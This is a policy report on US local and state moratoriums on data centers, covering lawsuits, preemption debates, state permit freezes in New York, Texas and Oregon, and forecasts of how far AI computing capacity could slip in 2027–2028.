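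The decision makes it harder for Ohio developers to avoid a moratorium by filing quickly. A developer may need months of reviews before it can submit the application that would protect it, while a council can pass a moratorium in one meeting.

Developers have also struggled to win approval by arguing that officials missed a deadline. In Hood County, Texas, they argued that two campuses, Project Red and Project Yellow, deserved automatic approval because officials had missed a 30-day limit. The court rejected the claim after the defendants argued that the limit didn't apply to the type of plan the developers had filed. The companies indicated that they would appeal, KTTZ (2026) reported. In Muncy Township, Pennsylvania, a 100-acre project did receive a deemed approval, but a judge has allowed two landowners' challenge to proceed, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Judge says appeal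 of Muncy Township data center’s ‘deemed approval’ can move* (2026).

A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed another developer's suit against a moratorium, partly because the developer was inconsistent about what property interest it claimed, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The developer can file again. Other developers may have the same problem, since they often hold only an option on land until they have their approvals.

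Several other cases had no reported final ruling:

- **Gibraltar, Michigan:** Two companies filed a federal suit in August, claiming that a moratorium had unlawfully stopped their application, according to Petrus (2026), in *Data center developer sues Gibraltar, claiming moratorium unlawfully halted project*. They want to build a 100-megawatt data center on a former steel site, Allnutt (2026), in *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium*, reported.
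- **Imperial County, California:** The county reversed its approval of a building of nearly a million square feet, which would be the state's largest data center, and then froze all new projects. A judge voiced skepticism about the county's reasons, according to Trellis' *California Judge Skeptical of County's Data Center Freeze*.
- **Andover Township, New Jersey:** National Land Developers sued in July after the township banned data centers, only months after officials had planned to rezone an industrial site for one. Of the more than 25 New Jersey municipalities with bans, only Andover and Monroe Township had faced lawsuits by August 5, Hayes found.

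These cases are too few, and the state laws too different, to estimate how often developers will win, but they show why suing is a poor way to save time. Bristolville waited a year after submitting its plan and lost, and winning would only have restarted the village's review. A council that loses a case over a moratorium can usually still reject the project on other grounds. A developer that wins a takings claim would receive money but not necessarily a permit.

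The threat of a lawsuit may affect more projects than court rulings do. In Forsyth County, North Carolina, a proposed moratorium failed in the week of October 1 after the county attorney warned of possible legal challenges (Laissle, 2026, *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*). A $100 million claim could be frightening for a small county even if the developer would probably lose.

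### Will the states override local bans?

State governments can override, or "preempt", local rules much more easily than Congress can, because local governments get their powers from the state. West Virginia has gone furthest, with a 2025 law that stops cities and counties from limiting large data center projects "in any way". Its legislature cited competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks. New Hampshire considered a milder version.

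Many states have overridden local zoning to allow more homes, which offers a precedent for overturning data center bans. They did so on the theory that neighbors bear the nuisance of construction while the whole state benefits from growth. But Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argued that this approach was unlikely to work for data centers because state politicians had joined the opposition.

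The record of state legislation supports Reason's argument. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026) compared 473 recent state and federal bills with 308 earlier ones. The share that would create or increase incentives for data centers fell from 32% to 11%. By the end of July, 47 of the newer bills, all from the states, had become law or been adopted as resolutions. Sixteen imposed new regulations, nine cut existing incentives, and only two increased them. Some bills gave local governments more zoning power over data centers or required them to use it.

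Pennsylvania has done almost the opposite of preemption. It made the local government's consent a condition for state permits, according to McGuireWoods. A developer there who gets a court to strike down a moratorium might still need that government's consent to get a state permit.

Governors were already cautious about overriding local zoning before the 2026 wave of bans. In April 2025, Arizona Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed a bill that would have exempted small nuclear reactors at data centers from local zoning in less populous counties, according to the law firm Snell & Wilmer.

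### What Washington has tried

President Trump, the most prominent supporter of data centers, wrote on August 31 that communities that reject them would "end up being backwards and poor". His July 2025 executive order sped up federal permits and directed the Commerce Department to offer loans, grants and tax incentives to projects that include data centers needing more than 100 megawatts, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025).

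Faster federal permits don't help a developer who is waiting for a rezoning. Executive orders direct federal agencies, and Trump's do not override state authority over land use, zoning or utilities, according to MultiState, which tracks state legislation. A December 2025 order proposed a federal law that would preempt state AI laws but exempt state data center laws. The order also told agencies to look for funding they could withhold from states with "onerous AI laws", and the Center for American Progress noted that this part had no such exemption. A state could conceivably lose money over its data center rules, but the order does not cancel any local moratorium.

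Congress came closer to overriding local rules in May 2025, before most of them existed. The House passed a budget bill that would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws that restricted AI systems. The bill didn't mention data centers, but it defined AI systems to include hardware. *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability*, from the Center for American Progress Action, which opposed the provision, argues that it would have covered local limits on data centers. The National Conference of State Legislatures had the same concern. Ordinary zoning rules might have survived because the bill exempted generally applicable laws, but a moratorium aimed only at AI data centers would have been vulnerable. The Senate removed the provision before the bill became law.

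Republicans have since been divided. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that the House Judiciary Committee dropped the Protect American AI Act, which would have limited lawsuits over data centers' environmental reviews, after Kentucky Republican Thomas Massie said that "no industry deserves special treatment under the law". Senator Tom Cotton proposed reducing federal regulation of data centers that supply their own power. His proposal would make projects like GW Ranch easier to build, but not in a county that has banned them.

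By mid-September, the House had overwhelmingly passed a bill on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). The bill would require state regulators to consider charging data centers for the power they use, but it does not change zoning rules.

One Republican proposal would protect local bans. Representative Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania introduced the Local Control Protection Act in June to shield local governments from lawsuits when they refuse a data center. According to Ripon Advance's *Bresnahan’s Local Control Protection Act addresses data center development* (2026), Bresnahan said developers can force a borough to choose between approving a project its residents don't want and draining its budget in court.

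The practical argument for local control is that a bad site mostly harms the people nearby. The National Conference of State Legislatures warned that federal preemption could raise electricity costs, weaken zoning protections and strain existing infrastructure. Supporters of preemption reply that the whole country benefits from AI capacity, so a few hundred councils shouldn't be able to limit it. So far, the local bans appear to delay only a small share of that capacity, which weakens the case for overriding them.

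### What federal law can do to zoning

Congress probably has the power to override local data center bans. It can regulate interstate commerce, and lower courts have widely treated the internet as part of that commerce. According to Legis1's summary of a September Congressional Research Service report, Congress could use this power to regulate where and how companies build data centers, or to remove state and local limits. No court has ruled on whether the power covers data centers, so opponents would almost certainly sue.

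Congress has overridden local land use decisions before. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 left towns in charge of zoning for cell towers but barred them from effectively prohibiting wireless service and required them to decide on applications within a reasonable time. A similar law for data centers could forbid outright bans but let councils set rules for noise, water and distance from houses. Scott Segal (2026), a lawyer at Bracewell, expected the country to keep building data centers whatever local governments did. Bloomberg Law's report on his view cited federal fights over gas pipelines and long-distance power lines as precedents.

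Under the Constitution, Congress can make a local ban unenforceable, but it can't order state or local officials to carry out a federal program. This limit, known as the anti-commandeering doctrine, would make it difficult for Congress to force a council to rezone a site. Congress can also offer money to states that cooperate, if the conditions are clear and the states have a real choice.

Local zoning has much less force on federal land. Responding to a proposal for a data center on federal land near Boulder City, Nevada, a candidate for office told Heatmap that Washington was trying to do "an end run around zoning". Congress could require projects on federal land to follow local rules, as the AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* recommends. Without such a law, a developer would still need electricity, water and road access,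 some of which may depend on the local governments that opposed the project.

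## Which later state and county freezes reach the largest projects?

Between July and November 2026, New York, Texas and Oregon stopped issuing some of the state permits that data centers need, and Loudoun County, Virginia, the country's largest data center market, paused its own approvals. These freezes can stop large projects that the town moratoriums missed. Texas resumed issuing environmental permits in mid-November, but its governor-elect has promised a longer freeze.

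### Why a state can stop projects that a town can't

A developer can avoid a town's moratorium by moving to the next county, but it needs the same state permits anywhere in the state. *Find, Track & Challenge TCEQ Permits for Data Centers* (Guerra and Rose, 2026), a guide for campaigners, lists diesel generators, gas turbines, water rights, cooling systems, wastewater and fuel storage among the things that the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) regulates at data centers. Almost every large data center has backup generators, so even a site that takes all its power from the grid probably needs some authorization from the agency.

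Some of the largest campuses also need state permits for their main power supply. In Shackelford County, Texas, Vantage Data Centers is building a campus for OpenAI that will run on an onsite gas plant. *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026) reported that Vantage was putting up all ten buildings at once, although the plant had a permit for only 709 megawatts, less than half of what the campus needs. The rest depends on a second permit, for 2.6 gigawatts. Anthropic's campus south of Dallas, which Nexus Data Centers is developing, has a permit for about 490 megawatts of a planned 1.6 gigawatts. Its power plant won't connect to any utility.

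A local moratorium on new projects would probably come too late to stop either campus. A freeze on air permits could still leave the finished buildings short of power, even if the developers had a vested right to complete them.

A state freeze, like a local moratorium, doesn't delay a developer who already has the permits or won't need them until the freeze ends. The table shows what each freeze covers, based on Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), Cobler's *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (2026), Cornfield's *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months* (2026), and the November article by Barkin and colleagues.

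| Where | Start in 2026 | What officials stopped | Minimum size | End | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | July 14 | Discretionary state environmental permits | 50 MW | When the state finishes an environmental study, in about a year | Foley & Lardner |
| Texas (grid) | August 3 | New data center connections to the ERCOT grid | Not given | No fixed date; audit report due December 10 | Cobler, Barkin and colleagues |
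| Texas (environment) | September 21 | All TCEQ permits for data centers | None | Permits resumed in mid-November | Cobler, Thomas |
| Oregon | October 9, extending an earlier freeze on state land | Air and water-discharge permits | Not given | July 1, 2027 | Barkin and colleagues |
| Loudoun County, Virginia | November | County approvals for data centers and substations | Not given | After 12 months | Cornfield |

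### New York's executive order

Governor Kathy Hochul imposed New York's freeze through Executive Order 62, which didn't need a vote in the legislature. According to Kosek and Lee (2026), in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, the order directs the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to hold applications "in abeyance", neither granting nor refusing them during the freeze. The order covers only discretionary permits, which officials can refuse after weighing a project's effects, and not permits that the department must grant to anyone who meets fixed requirements.

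The order applies to expansions as well as new sites, unless the department had declared the application complete before July 14, according to PoliticsNY's *New York pauses permits for largest data centers* (2026). A developer therefore can't avoid the freeze by adding a large building to an existing campus if the building needs one of these permits. An agency usually declares an application complete once it has every document it asked for, so a developer who applied in June but hadn't yet submitted a water study the department requested would have to wait.

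New York's pause exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* lists the Empire AI consortium and facilities for quantum computing or biomedical research as examples. A commercial campus for training AI models would not normally qualify for the exemption.

New York's freeze order has no fixed deadline, as Foley & Lardner point out. Utility regulators at the Department of Public Service had 60 days, until mid-September, to open a proceeding on large data centers, according to Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026). They must then complete an environmental impact statement covering the grid, water, air quality and host communities. Hochul has said that this will take about a year, and MeriTalk SLG describes the pause as lasting "up to one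 year", but the freeze could last longer if the study is late.

Local governments can still issue their own permits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) therefore says that the order is not a blanket ban, and that a project above 50 megawatts may avoid it if the developer needs only local approvals. But Kosek and Lee warn that the order "reaches further than its text first suggests". Both views can be right, because most projects of that size probably need some discretionary state approval. Developers who need a state permit can use the pause to get their zoning approved.

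On June 4, New York's legislature passed a bill for a broader freeze, which would pause state permits for new data centers of 20 megawatts or more for a year, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). A 30-megawatt data center would have to wait under the bill but not under Hochul's order. The bill would also create separate electric and water rates for large data centers and set renewable energy targets for them. Hochul issued the order instead of acting on the bill, according to Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*.

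### The two freezes in Texas

Texas Governor Greg Abbott froze approvals in two steps, both through letters to state agencies. On August 3, he ordered the Public Utility Commission and the grid operator ERCOT to audit every data center in the interconnection queue before any could move forward. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) put grid connection requests at over 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record peak demand. About 90% of new requests came from data centers, although developers will probably never build most of those data centers.

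The audit covers developers' tax breaks, electricity and water use, cooling technology, ownership, and plans to limit noise and other effects on neighbors. ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026). Abbott wrote that regulators must deny any project that fails to comply, so the audit could end some projects as well as delay them.

By late August, ERCOT was aiming to finish the audit in December, according to *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026). Barkin and colleagues gave December 10 as the target for ERCOT's report and cautioned that filing it would not by itself reopen permitting. On December 4, KWBU's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported that ERCOT was asking developers for permission to publish their answers. If many refuse, the public may learn little about individual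 projects.

The August order did not cover campuses that generate all their own power and never connect to the grid. Abbott extended the freeze to them on September 21 by telling the TCEQ to stop issuing any permits to data centers until two audits were finished. One was ERCOT's, and the other was a similar audit by the Texas Water Development Board, which plans the state's water supply. Abbott argued that the TCEQ would need the results to judge future applications.

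Neither freeze came from a new law, so Abbott's successor can presumably keep, lift or restart them without one. This makes them easier to impose than New York's bill would have been, but less predictable for developers.

### Did Texas stop issuing permits?

Texas did not completely stop permitting data centers at first. Baddour (2026), in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*, reports that FracTracker Alliance and the consumer group Public Citizen identified 35 permitting actions by regulators in the weeks after Abbott's order. Foxhall (2026), in *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*, reported on October 20 that the TCEQ replied that it was complying with the order.

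Two days later, *Despite Abbott moratorium, Texas kept on issuing data center permits* (Sundeen, 2026) reported that the agency had suspended the permits issued since the freeze and shut down its automatic filing system. That system may explain the agency's earlier reply, since staff could have stopped approving applications while the software kept approving them. But by suspending the permits, the agency in effect accepted that it should not have issued them.

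The freeze seems to have held for the most important permits. Thomas and his colleagues at the data company Cleanview check the state's air permit database every day, and for almost two months they found no new permits for gas plants meant to power data centers. Many of the 35 actions were therefore probably for less important things, such as stormwater or backup generators.

The TCEQ resumed issuing permits on November 16, eight weeks after the freeze began. Public Citizen's *Lame-Duck Data Center Rush* (2026) criticized the agency for doing so without telling the public. The governor's office and the agency confirmed the change to reporters, and Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) described it as the end of Abbott's pause. ERCOT's report was still more than three weeks away, so the agency had not waited for the audits Abbott had set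 as a condition.

SpaceX received one of the first permits, for a data center campus outside Brownsville, near its Starbase launch site. The permit allows 35 temporary gas turbines, followed by eight permanent ones. *35 Gas Turbines, One Data-Processing Code* (2026), an article about the application on the local news site The 956 Report, put the temporary turbines' capacity at about 748 megawatts. SpaceX capped their nitrogen oxide emissions 1.14 tons below a federal threshold, presumably to qualify for a simpler permit.

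Other gas plants got permits in the same few days, and Thomas counted 2.9 gigawatts in all. His satellite images showed that SpaceX had begun installing turbines before it had its permit, so a freeze on permits doesn't necessarily stop work at a site. But a developer who builds without a permit risks penalties and may not be allowed to run the equipment.

### What the next Texas governor has promised

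Abbott lost the November 3 election for Texas governor to Democrat Gina Hinojosa. During the campaign, she promised an "immediate moratorium on data centers" until the legislature passed "real protections" for Texans (Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*). She told KTAB News before the election that the moratorium would apply to "any new permits".

Hinojosa's conditions go well beyond an audit. She wants developers to hire union labor, give up nondisclosure agreements, and prove that households won't pay more for electricity or water. She would also end subsidies for data center companies, make their water contracts unenforceable when they threaten a community's supply, and give residents a say in whether one comes to their community. Abbott's freeze could end once state agencies had finished their audits, but legislators would have to pass new laws before Hinojosa's could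 end.

Abbott remains governor until January 19, and the regular legislative session runs from January 12 to May 31, 2027. If Hinojosa stops permits on her first day and lifts the freeze when legislators pass the laws at the end of the session, the new freeze would last a little over four months. If she keeps it until the laws take effect in late summer, it would last about seven. Before the election, Barkin and colleagues estimated that the Texas freeze could last between eight months and almost a year, but they counted from September and assumed the freeze would be continuous.

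Hinojosa's pledge covers new permits, so those issued under Abbott would probably stay valid. Developers now have a strong reason to get their permits before January 19. Thomas found 38 pending applications for gas plants that would power data centers, and expected the state to approve some of them by then. The second permit for Vantage's campus seemed likely to be among them, because before the freeze the agency had planned to issue it on December 15, but the Nexus campus faced much more risk.

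The TCEQ doesn't decide who connects to the grid, so the permits it has issued since November don't lift the August hold on connections. They mainly help campuses that can run on their own power. Developers who need the ERCOT grid still have to get through the audit, and Hinojosa could keep the hold in place afterward.

### Oregon's freeze on state land and permits

Oregon first froze the use of state land for data centers. A state can refuse to lease or sell its own land without changing zoning, but that doesn't affect developers who build on private land. On October 9, the state extended the freeze to air and water-discharge permits, through July 1, 2027, according to Barkin and colleagues.

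The extension matters much more than the original freeze because it covers projects on private land. A developer who needs an air permit for generators or turbines could have to wait almost nine months. Water-discharge permits matter most for data centers that release used cooling water into a river or stream. A data center with closed-loop cooling might not need one, and one that sends its wastewater to a city treatment plant might be covered by the city's permit.

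Oregon's freeze has a fixed end date, so developers can plan around it more easily than around New York's study or Hinojosa's conditions. A developer who expects to need an air permit in August 2027 can work on the design, the zoning application and the grid request until then. But officials have already widened the freeze once, and they could extend it.

### Loudoun County's 12-month pause

Loudoun County's pause is one of hundreds of local restrictions, but it covers the county with the most data centers in the country. In November, the county's supervisors voted to delay approvals for data centers and electrical substations for 12 months, Cornfield reported. SemiAnalysis's September and October estimates of the capacity that local moratoriums would delay came out before the vote, so neither includes projects held up by Loudoun's pause.

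A developer that already has every county approval should be able to keep building, because the pause applies to new approvals. Some developers that still need approvals may have a vested right to build, since Virginia can protect developers earlier than most states do.

Because the pause covers substations, it is stronger than most local moratoriums. A substation lowers the voltage from transmission lines so that a data center can use the power. If the county approves a building but not its substation, the developer could finish the building and be unable to run it at full capacity. One substation can also serve several data centers, so delaying it may affect projects that the pause would otherwise miss.

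A 12-month wait for a substation is also more likely to delay a data center's opening than a 12-month wait for a site plan, because the utility can't deliver power without the substation. The effect on AI capacity therefore depends on how many approved data centers in the county still need a new substation.

### What voters decided on November 3

Voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures on data centers, and Bickerton reported that the vast majority backed some kind of restriction or ban. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites the same total from CNBC. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Before the election, Merino's *Voters will decide on 41 data center ballot measures amid rising backlash* (2026) also counted 41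 measures, but in eight states, so the two lists may not match exactly.

These were local measures, so they have the same limits as the ordinances that councils passed in the summer. They may last longer, though, because a council may be reluctant to overrule its own voters, and in some places may need another public vote to reverse a ban.

The races for governor matter more for state permits. Barkin and colleagues examined 13 states with large planned additions for 2028, ten of which were electing a governor. Nine of the 20 nominees wanted to pause new construction, and the other 11 wanted to set conditions for it. Each party was about evenly split between the two positions. In Ohio and Oregon, both nominees supported a pause.

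When Heatmap reviewed the states in September, at least 15 had moratorium bills in progress, but few if any seemed likely to become law soon. New Hampshire was the state most likely to follow New York and Texas. Its Republican governor, Kelly Ayotte, planned to put a moratorium in the 2027 budget. In Arizona, Attorney General Kris Mayes, a Democrat, called for a statewide pause, citing the electric grid and cuts to the state's water supply.

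Newsweek found that members of Congress who supported data centers were more likely to lose their seats than those who opposed them. This is weak evidence that supporting data centers reduced their vote, because Democrats gained seats across the country and many incumbents may have lost for other reasons.

### How far did local pressure cause the state freezes?

New York has the most direct evidence. Hodgson Russ wrote that communities had been complaining more about data centers' water and energy use, and that legislators passed their bill in response. Hochul then chose a narrower measure, an executive order. Local complaints were not the only reason for the order, which also cited nearly 12 gigawatts of requests in the state's interconnection queue, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). More than 8 of those gigawatts had joined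 the queue in 2025, which would have worried grid planners even without local objections.

In Texas, the election appears to have prompted the change in policy. In November 2025, Abbott had called the state "the epicenter of AI development" during a visit by Google's CEO. E&E News' *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold* described the August order as a "striking reversal" by a governor up for reelection, and Cobler linked the September freeze to growing anger in Texas communities. Hinojosa had already called for a moratorium in July. In a University of Texas poll from August, 57% of registered voters opposed a data center in their own community and 30% supported one.

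The timing fits that explanation. Abbott froze the permits six weeks before the election, and the TCEQ resumed them less than two weeks after he lost, before ERCOT's report was due. The agency may have had other reasons to resume, such as getting the information it needed early. But if the audits had been the main reason for the freeze, waiting for them would have made more sense.

Local opposition and state pressure also combined in Henderson County, Texas. In July, the developer Diode dropped a proposed data center near Cedar Creek Lake after deciding that it met neither the governor's directives nor community expectations, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *East Texas Data Center Withdraws After Falling Short Of Governor Abbott’s Standards* (2026). The governor's office had an interest in taking credit for the withdrawal, so its announcement isn't good evidence of whether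 local opposition or state pressure mattered more.

It's much harder to show that the local bans themselves led to the state freezes. Texas had hardly any local bans when Abbott acted, and Hill County had already dropped its moratorium. Residents whose counties had little power to refuse a project may even have had more reason to turn to the governor.

New Hampshire has the clearest link between a single local fight and a proposed state freeze. Heatmap reported that Ayotte supported a moratorium after opposition to a possible hyperscale project at a former coal plant in the small town of Bow. According to Cornfield, the Loudoun County vote came as a backlash against development intensified across Northern Virginia. In Oregon, both nominees for governor supported a pause, which suggests that it was popular statewide but doesn't show that local fights persuaded the state to act.

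## How late could US AI computing capacity arrive?

The state freezes can hold up far more capacity than the local bans, but a developer waiting for a frozen permit is usually also waiting for power, electrical equipment, workers, chips or money. A late permit delays a data center's opening only if everything else would have been ready before the permit.

### What else a data center waits for

Connecting to the grid is often the slowest part of a data center project. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the wait at seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas, so many developers build their own gas plants.

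Electrical equipment can also take years to arrive. In June 2026, suppliers were quoting waits of three to five years for tap-changer bushings, small components that a large transformer can't ship without. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric had filled their main production lines three to four years ahead. Buyers reserve a place by paying in advance, typically 10% to 15% for onsite power systems, which favors hyperscalers over developers with less cash.

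These long order books also limit how much one stopped project reduces national computing capacity. If a developer loses a site and gives up its transformers, the manufacturer can sell them to the next buyer in line, whose data center may then open sooner. Adding up the delayed projects can therefore overstate the loss.

Labor is short too. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, builders complain of workers who don't show up and vendors who deliver late. Some developers have turned to prefabricated parts, which need fewer skilled workers on site. DataOne tried this at a New Jersey campus for the cloud company Nebius, and planned in March 2025 to finish the first 50 megawatts in four months. Late suppliers added two months, and installing the electrical and cooling systems took much longer than putting up the building. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the job took ten or eleven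 months, which is fast for the industry. Still, the delay of six or seven months was as long as many moratoriums, and they don't attribute any of it to permits.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect that memory and logic chips could replace buildings and power as the main constraint on AI computing capacity in 2027 and 2028. A late building would then delay capacity less, because some of its chips would have been late anyway and the rest could go into another building with room.

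Data center construction and investment were still accelerating by the summer, despite limits on power, workers and community support, according to research from Synergy Research Group, JLL and Uptime Institute that Vincent (2026) summarized in *Reports*. In the same month as Vincent, Korolov (2026) reported in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* that power shortages and other constraints were delaying projects beyond those affected by moratoriums.

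### Several obstacles at one site

It can be hard to tell which obstacle delayed a project. Project Jupiter, a campus that STACK Infrastructure and Oracle are planning in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, had trouble with permits, fuel and neighbors at the same time. Knuhtsen and colleagues tracked the project through public filings.

The campus was to run on two onsite gas plants. The state environment department had aimed to decide on the plants' air permits by April 22, 2026. In March it pushed the target date to July 21 and ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 comments and the applicant's plan to change the applications. In April, Oracle withdrew the applications for gas turbines and applied to use fuel cells, which would emit far less nitrogen oxide.

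But fuel cells also need gas, and the only planned supply was an unbuilt pipeline. The state land office had refused to let it cross state land. In May, federal regulators opened a full review and asked for alternative routes, and the pipeline company replied that no workable alternative existed. SemiAnalysis moved its forecast for the first power to 2029. On June 10, Oracle still told investors it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027.

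Even if New Mexico had issued the air permits in April, the campus would have had to wait for gas. The pipeline still needed government approvals, so the problem wasn't only a shortage of equipment. There was no local ban, but organized opposition slowed each step. Anyone who divides delayed capacity between "permits" and "other causes" has to decide how to classify sites like this one.

### The dispute over delays in 2026

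Forecasters were debating data center delays well before the summer's bans. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported an estimate from the data company Sightline Climate that as many as half of the projects due worldwide in 2026 could be late. Among announced projects, Sightline found about 5 gigawatts under construction and up to 11 gigawatts with no sign of construction. Construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, so developers would have to build much faster than usual to finish those 11 gigawatts in 2026.

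Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis disputed Sightline's estimate in June, after several outlets had turned it into a claim that half of US capacity was "canceled". Axios presented Sightline's figures as worldwide, but Knuhtsen and colleagues described them as covering the United States, with roughly 12 gigawatts due and 5 under construction. They counted more than 5 gigawatts under construction at two hyperscalers alone, excluding buildings that other developers were putting up.

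SemiAnalysis used its own site-by-site database. It generally treats a project as high-risk until the developer has at least two of the following: land, a source of power and permits. Most of the projects Sightline expected to be late had never been in SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that Sightline mainly tracks large, publicly announced projects, for which inexperienced developers often give unrealistic dates.

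Both firms could be right about their own lists, since half of the announced projects could be late while nearly all of the capacity that SemiAnalysis expected arrives on time. Sightline's other figures suggest that its list is partial. It counted nearly 6 gigawatts of new capacity in 2025, while SemiAnalysis expects about 50 worldwide in 2027. A difference in what the two firms count is a much more likely explanation for that gap than an eightfold increase in two years.

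SemiAnalysis has the better evidence on how much was under construction, since a satellite image can show a building that a list of announcements misses. Its evidence that the projects will finish on time is weaker. Knuhtsen and colleagues point out that their forecast for hyperscalers' own North American buildings at the end of 2026 had moved by only about 1% in six months, but a stable forecast can still be wrong, and the year wasn't over. Sightline had actual results for 2025, when more than a quarter of the 110 projects due were late.

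### How firm is the forecast for 2027?

Barkin and colleagues expected 33.8 gigawatts of data center capacity in SemiAnalysis's top 20 states in 2027. By November, about 25 gigawatts of that was already under construction. Most of the campuses being built have passed the stage at which a zoning moratorium could stop them.

The remaining 8 or 9 gigawatts are less certain. If construction takes 12 to 18 months, a project that breaks ground in December 2026 will open between December 2027 and the middle of 2028. Much of this capacity could therefore open after 2027 even if every state kept issuing permits.

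Some forecasts are far lower. Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter said on a podcast that SemiAnalysis's forecast was too aggressive and that only about 25 gigawatts would be built in 2027. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues replied that satellite images showed more than 24 gigawatts in an advanced stage of construction at just 40 campuses, all due in 2027. Most were more than halfway done and already had their outdoor cooling and electrical equipment. Gerstner called his number a "hunch", so the satellite images are better evidence, but they don't rule out delays in the last stage of construction, when the Nebius campus lost much of its time.

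Synergy Research Group, which studies the data center market, had a lower count for the United States. In July, Haranas (2026) reported in *US Data Center Capacity Will 'Double' Despite 'Local' Concerns* that Synergy had found more than 700 planned facilities totaling 45 gigawatts and expected US capacity to double in three years.

| Forecaster | Area | Period | New capacity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
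| SemiAnalysis | World | 2027 | About 50 GW | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
| Brad Gerstner | World | 2027 | About 25 GW | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
| SemiAnalysis | Top 20 US states | 2027 | 33.8 GW | Barkin and colleagues |
| SynMax | United States | 2027 | Low 20s of GW | Business Report |
| SemiAnalysis | United States | 2028 | 62.2 GW | Barkin and colleagues |
| Synergy | United States | "Next few years" | 45 GW | Haranas |

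SemiAnalysis's US forecasts for 2027 and 2028 add up to about 100 gigawatts, more than twice the entire pipeline Synergy reports. The firms may measure capacity differently, but the gap is many times the 2.3 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expected local moratoriums to delay. For anyone planning around US computing capacity in 2028, the disagreement between forecasters is a bigger source of uncertainty than the local bans.

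### What could slip in 2028

Developers had not started building most of the 62.2 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expected for 2028. That figure is new capacity minus whatever companies retire. Texas accounts for close to 30% of it.

A Texas data center that is due to open in July 2028 and takes 12 to 18 months to build has to break ground between January and July 2027, when Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa's promised freeze on new permits may be in force. A project due in December 2028 can start as late as December 2027, when Texas may be issuing permits again. Delays therefore look more likely in the first half of 2028 than in the second, although a backlog of applications could spread them into later months.

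Some developers can start building before they have every permit, as Vantage did at its Texas campus for OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Nomura Sees Greater Permitting Risk for Data Center Projects Planned for 2028* (2026) cites a CNBC report that Hinojosa's moratorium would exempt projects under construction. If the exemption covers the air permits for their power plants, developers who break ground before the moratorium begins could avoid most of the delay. If it covers only the buildings, they could finish data centers without enough power to run them.

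Before the election, Barkin and colleagues calculated how much 2028 capacity was in states that might pause construction. If the pro-pause candidate won every race that had one, the total would be roughly 30 gigawatts. If the less restrictive candidates won, it would be 5.7 gigawatts, mostly in Ohio and Oregon, where both nominees supported a pause.

The result was much closer to the higher figure. According to 金融界's *SemiAnalysis深度：11月选举如何影响算力增量？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the analysis, Texas has 41.3% of the 43.5 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expected in its 13 selected states, or about 18 gigawatts. Adding that to the 5.7 gigawatts gives nearly 24 gigawatts, before counting any other states whose winners promised a pause, which may include Georgia. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote that Democrats had won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia on promises to "pause or slow" data center construction, and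 cited an estimate by the investment bank Evercore that the three states have more than 40% of planned US capacity.

These totals overstate how much capacity would be delayed, because exposed capacity includes projects that already have their permits or won't need them during a pause. In SemiAnalysis's audit of local moratoriums, only 11% of the exposed capacity faced a likely delay. The share should be higher under a state freeze, which is harder to avoid, but it is unlikely to be close to 100%.

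Morales (2026), in *US data center capacity set to nearly double by 2028*, reported on December 8 that US capacity would nearly triple by 2028 if sites at risk of delay were included, and almost double if none of them opened in time. Roughly half of the projected growth is therefore at some risk.

### A worked example for Texas

This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that a freeze delays every project by the same length of time, and that without one, developers would have opened the 18 gigawatts planned for Texas steadily over the course of 2028, at 1.5 gigawatts a month.

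With a six-month delay, the Texas capacity due from July through December 2028 would open in 2029, which would lower the total at the end of 2028 by 9 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis expected the whole country to add about 5.2 gigawatts a month in 2028, so the reduction equals a little less than two months of national additions.

| Delay to all Texas capacity due in 2028 | Missing at the end of 2028 | Share of US additions that year | Equivalent in national additions |
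|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.5 GW | 7% | 0.9 months |
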